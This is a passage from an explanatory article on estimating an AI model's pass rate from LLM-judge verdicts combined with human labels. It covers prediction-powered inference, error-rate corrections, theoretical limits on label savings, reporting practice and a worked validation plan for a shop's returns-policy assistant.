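estimate = average verdict on N unlabelled replies − average of (verdict − human label) on n labelled replies

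A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose employees label 300 random replies and pass 240, while the judge passes 252 of the same replies. The gap is 4 points, so the estimate is 84 − 4, or 80%. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(v₁/n + v₂/N)

where v₁ is the variance of the differences between verdicts and human labels, and v₂ is the variance of the verdicts. With thousands of unlabelled replies, the second term almost disappears and the width depends on v₁. The better the judge matches people, the smaller v₁ becomes.

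A poor judge can make this interval wider than the one from the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled replies − judge's average on labelled replies)

The method ignores the judge when λ is 0 and is the same as the original version when λ is 1. In the shop's case, the best λ is about 0.65.

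The next table compares the methods for the shop's 300 labels, using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes the judge has graded so many replies that only the human labels limit precision.

| Method | Margin around 80% | Human labels that would give the same margin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.5 points | 300 |
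| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.9 points | 405 |
| The same with the best λ | ±3.6 points | 469 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±6.0 points | 169 |

At best, combining the judge's scores with the 300 human labels gives an estimate as precise as about 470 labels would. The shop would do better to ignore the judge and average the 300 labels than to use the sensitivity and specificity correction. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval for the correction to help. By their formula, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the correction can't beat human labels alone at any pass rate.

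### When the labels no longer fit

The advantage of the sensitivity and specificity correction is that it can remain accurate when the pass rate changes. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate rises to 90% and the shop reuses its old labels. The judge now passes 89.5%. Subtracting the old 4-point gap gives 85.5%, which is too low, whereas the correction gives exactly 90%.

This correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may not. Say the judge catches 95% of wrong deadlines and invented promises but only 25% of missing conditions, and half of the faulty replies are of each kind, which gives the specificity of 0.60. A new version of the assistant then stops giving wrong deadlines and inventing promises but omits conditions twice as often. It still gets 20% of replies wrong, but the judge now passes 91%, and the correction turns that into an estimate that 93% are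 right. The shop would report an improvement of 13 points when there was none. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs, which would help here if the shop knew which groups to separate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge ranked the more accurate model lower. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. Prediction-powered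 inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval also missed the true value.

ARES, the system that trains small judges on questions written from real passages, faces a similar risk. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used prediction-powered inference with their set of human labels to calculate an interval for each system, then ranked the systems by midpoint. Using one labelled set for several systems assumes that the judge errs about equally on all of them. They also used these labels to decide when to stop training the judge, although the method assumes that the judge was built without them. The judge may therefore look slightly better on the labelled replies than elsewhere, which would make the correction too small. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) adds that ARES's good results may not carry over to settings with only synthetic data.

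### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how far any such method could go. They assume that the human labels come from a random sample and that the method is unbiased, meaning right on average. For pass/fail verdicts, they prove that a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

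where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. More unlabelled replies can't raise this ceiling. For the shop's judge, ρ² is 0.36 and the factor is 1.56, which is how 300 labels came to be worth 469.

When a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers it grades, as is usually the case when an older model judges a new one, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Even the best possible method then at most doubles the value of the labels. This limit holds no matter how accurate the judge is, as long as the graded model is at least as accurate.

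The shop's judge is right on 88% of replies and its assistant on 80%, so this limit doesn't apply yet. But the judge would become less useful for measuring the assistant as the assistant improved. If the assistant reached 95% and the judge kept its error rates, the judge would be right on 93% of replies, less often than the assistant. The factor would fall to 1.25, so 300 labels combined with the judge's scores would give about the same precision as 375 labels alone.

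In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. These judges are old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it still applies to newer models even if they are stronger overall.

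Checking a reply against a policy may be much easier than writing the reply, so a judge could be more accurate than the assistant. If it makes half as many mistakes, the ceiling rises from two to four. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts also helped somewhat on MMLU.

ARES reports needing 78% fewer human annotations than its baseline, which would be a reduction by a factor of about 4.5. Dorner and colleagues found that earlier work with prediction-powered inference always reduced the labels needed by less than a factor of two. Part of the reduction in ARES probably comes from using one set of labels for several systems, where the baseline would label each separately.

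High agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving. Suppose 90% of replies are sound and a judge passes a random 90% without reading them. It agrees with people 82% of the time and its average pass rate is exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which replies are faulty. Agreement is also a weak guide to rankings. By another of their results, a judge with 88% agreement could be up to 12 points too generous to one assistant and 12 points too harsh to another.

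### What to report

Fiedler turns these problems into a checklist for anyone who publishes judge-based results. A report should state whether the scores are raw or corrected, which method corrected them, and whether people labeled outputs from every model or only one. It should give confidence intervals and state which sources of random variation they cover. It should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, and for a comparison, the difference in J between the models. If J is low or differs between models, researchers should weaken their claim rather than look for the method that gives the result they like best.

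A judge with a good J can still produce a misleading comparison between models after correction. On maths questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, and the judges' J values were not clearly different. The shared correction still put Gemma behind Qwen by 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero.

The shop's report might read: "The judge passed 84% of replies. After correction with 300 random human labels from the same month, we estimate that 80% were sound (95% interval 76% to 84%). The judge passed 228 of 240 sound replies and caught 36 of 60 faulty ones." The report should also include the uncertainty in the judge's specificity, which is estimated at 0.60 from only 60 faulty replies and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.71.

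### A validation plan for the returns-policy judge

The shop wants to know how many of its assistant's replies are sound, and whether its judge and labeller miss the same kind of fault. It could divide the work like this.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Answer customers | The assistant, from model family A |
| Write training replies | A model from family B |
| Label training replies | A model from family C |
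| Grade live replies | A small judge built on family D |
| Provide the reference labels | Two employees who know the policy, with a third to settle disagreements |

Models from four different families may still make the same mistakes. Before choosing the models, the shop should compare the candidates' errors on about 100 replies that employees have already labelled. It should then finalize the judge, its prompt and the rubric before the check begins.

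1. **Draw the sample.** The shop picks 300 replies at random from the past four weeks, whatever the judge said about them. A sample of flagged replies alone would leave out every fault that the judge passes. None of the 300 may be used to train or select the judge.
2. **Label it.** The employees read the query, the full policy and the reply, but no model's verdict. They note anything that could mislead the customer before they look at the rubric, because the rubric may lack the criterion that matters. If each reply takes three minutes, two people need 30 hours in total.
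3. **Run the models.** The judge and the labeller grade the same 300 replies.
4. **Plant errors.** Employees write 100 correct replies that state every relevant condition, and a program deletes one condition from each. The judge grades both versions, so that a judge that fails everything gets no credit.
5. **Check the orders.** For replies linked to an order, a program lists those that offer a refund or store credit on a sale item.

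Before calculating anything, someone should also read 15 or 20 of the model-written training replies, as Ballı recommends.

Suppose the employees find 60 faulty replies. The counts below are invented but match the earlier example.

| Fault | Found by people | Caught by judge | Caught by labeller | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline or remedy | 17 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Invented promise | 13 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
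| Missing condition | 30 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| Total | 60 | 36 | 35 | 24 |

If the two models' misses were unrelated, about 10 of the 60 faulty replies would be missed by both, not 24. Nearly all the excess is in one row, which points to a shared blind spot for missing conditions. The judge's specificity would be about 0.95 measured against the labeller's verdicts and 0.60 against the employees'. A merely careless judge would do badly against both. The planted errors provide a second test, since a judge with this blind spot should pass most of the replies from which the program deleted a condition.

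To find out whether the fault lies in the rubric or the judge, the shop can then add a criterion that requires a reply to state every condition that could change the outcome, and have the judge grade the 30 replies again. If the judge now catches most of them, the old rubric was incomplete. If it still passes them, the shop needs training examples of omissions with labels from people or from the deletion program, since the current labeller would mark many of them as sound. After either repair, the shop should draw a new random sample, because the old one has influenced the judge.

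The plan can't find faults that the employees overlook. If both employees wrongly believe that sale items qualify for store credit, they will pass the same misleading replies as the models, and their agreement will look reassuring. The order check may catch these replies if whoever wrote it read the policy correctly, because it doesn't depend on what the employees remember.

A sample can also miss rare faults. A sample of 300 replies has a 78% chance of including a fault that affects one reply in 200, but only a 26% chance of including one that affects one in 1,000. A sample from September contains no questions about Christmas gifts returned without a receipt or about next year's policy, so the shop will have to label new replies when those questions arrive.
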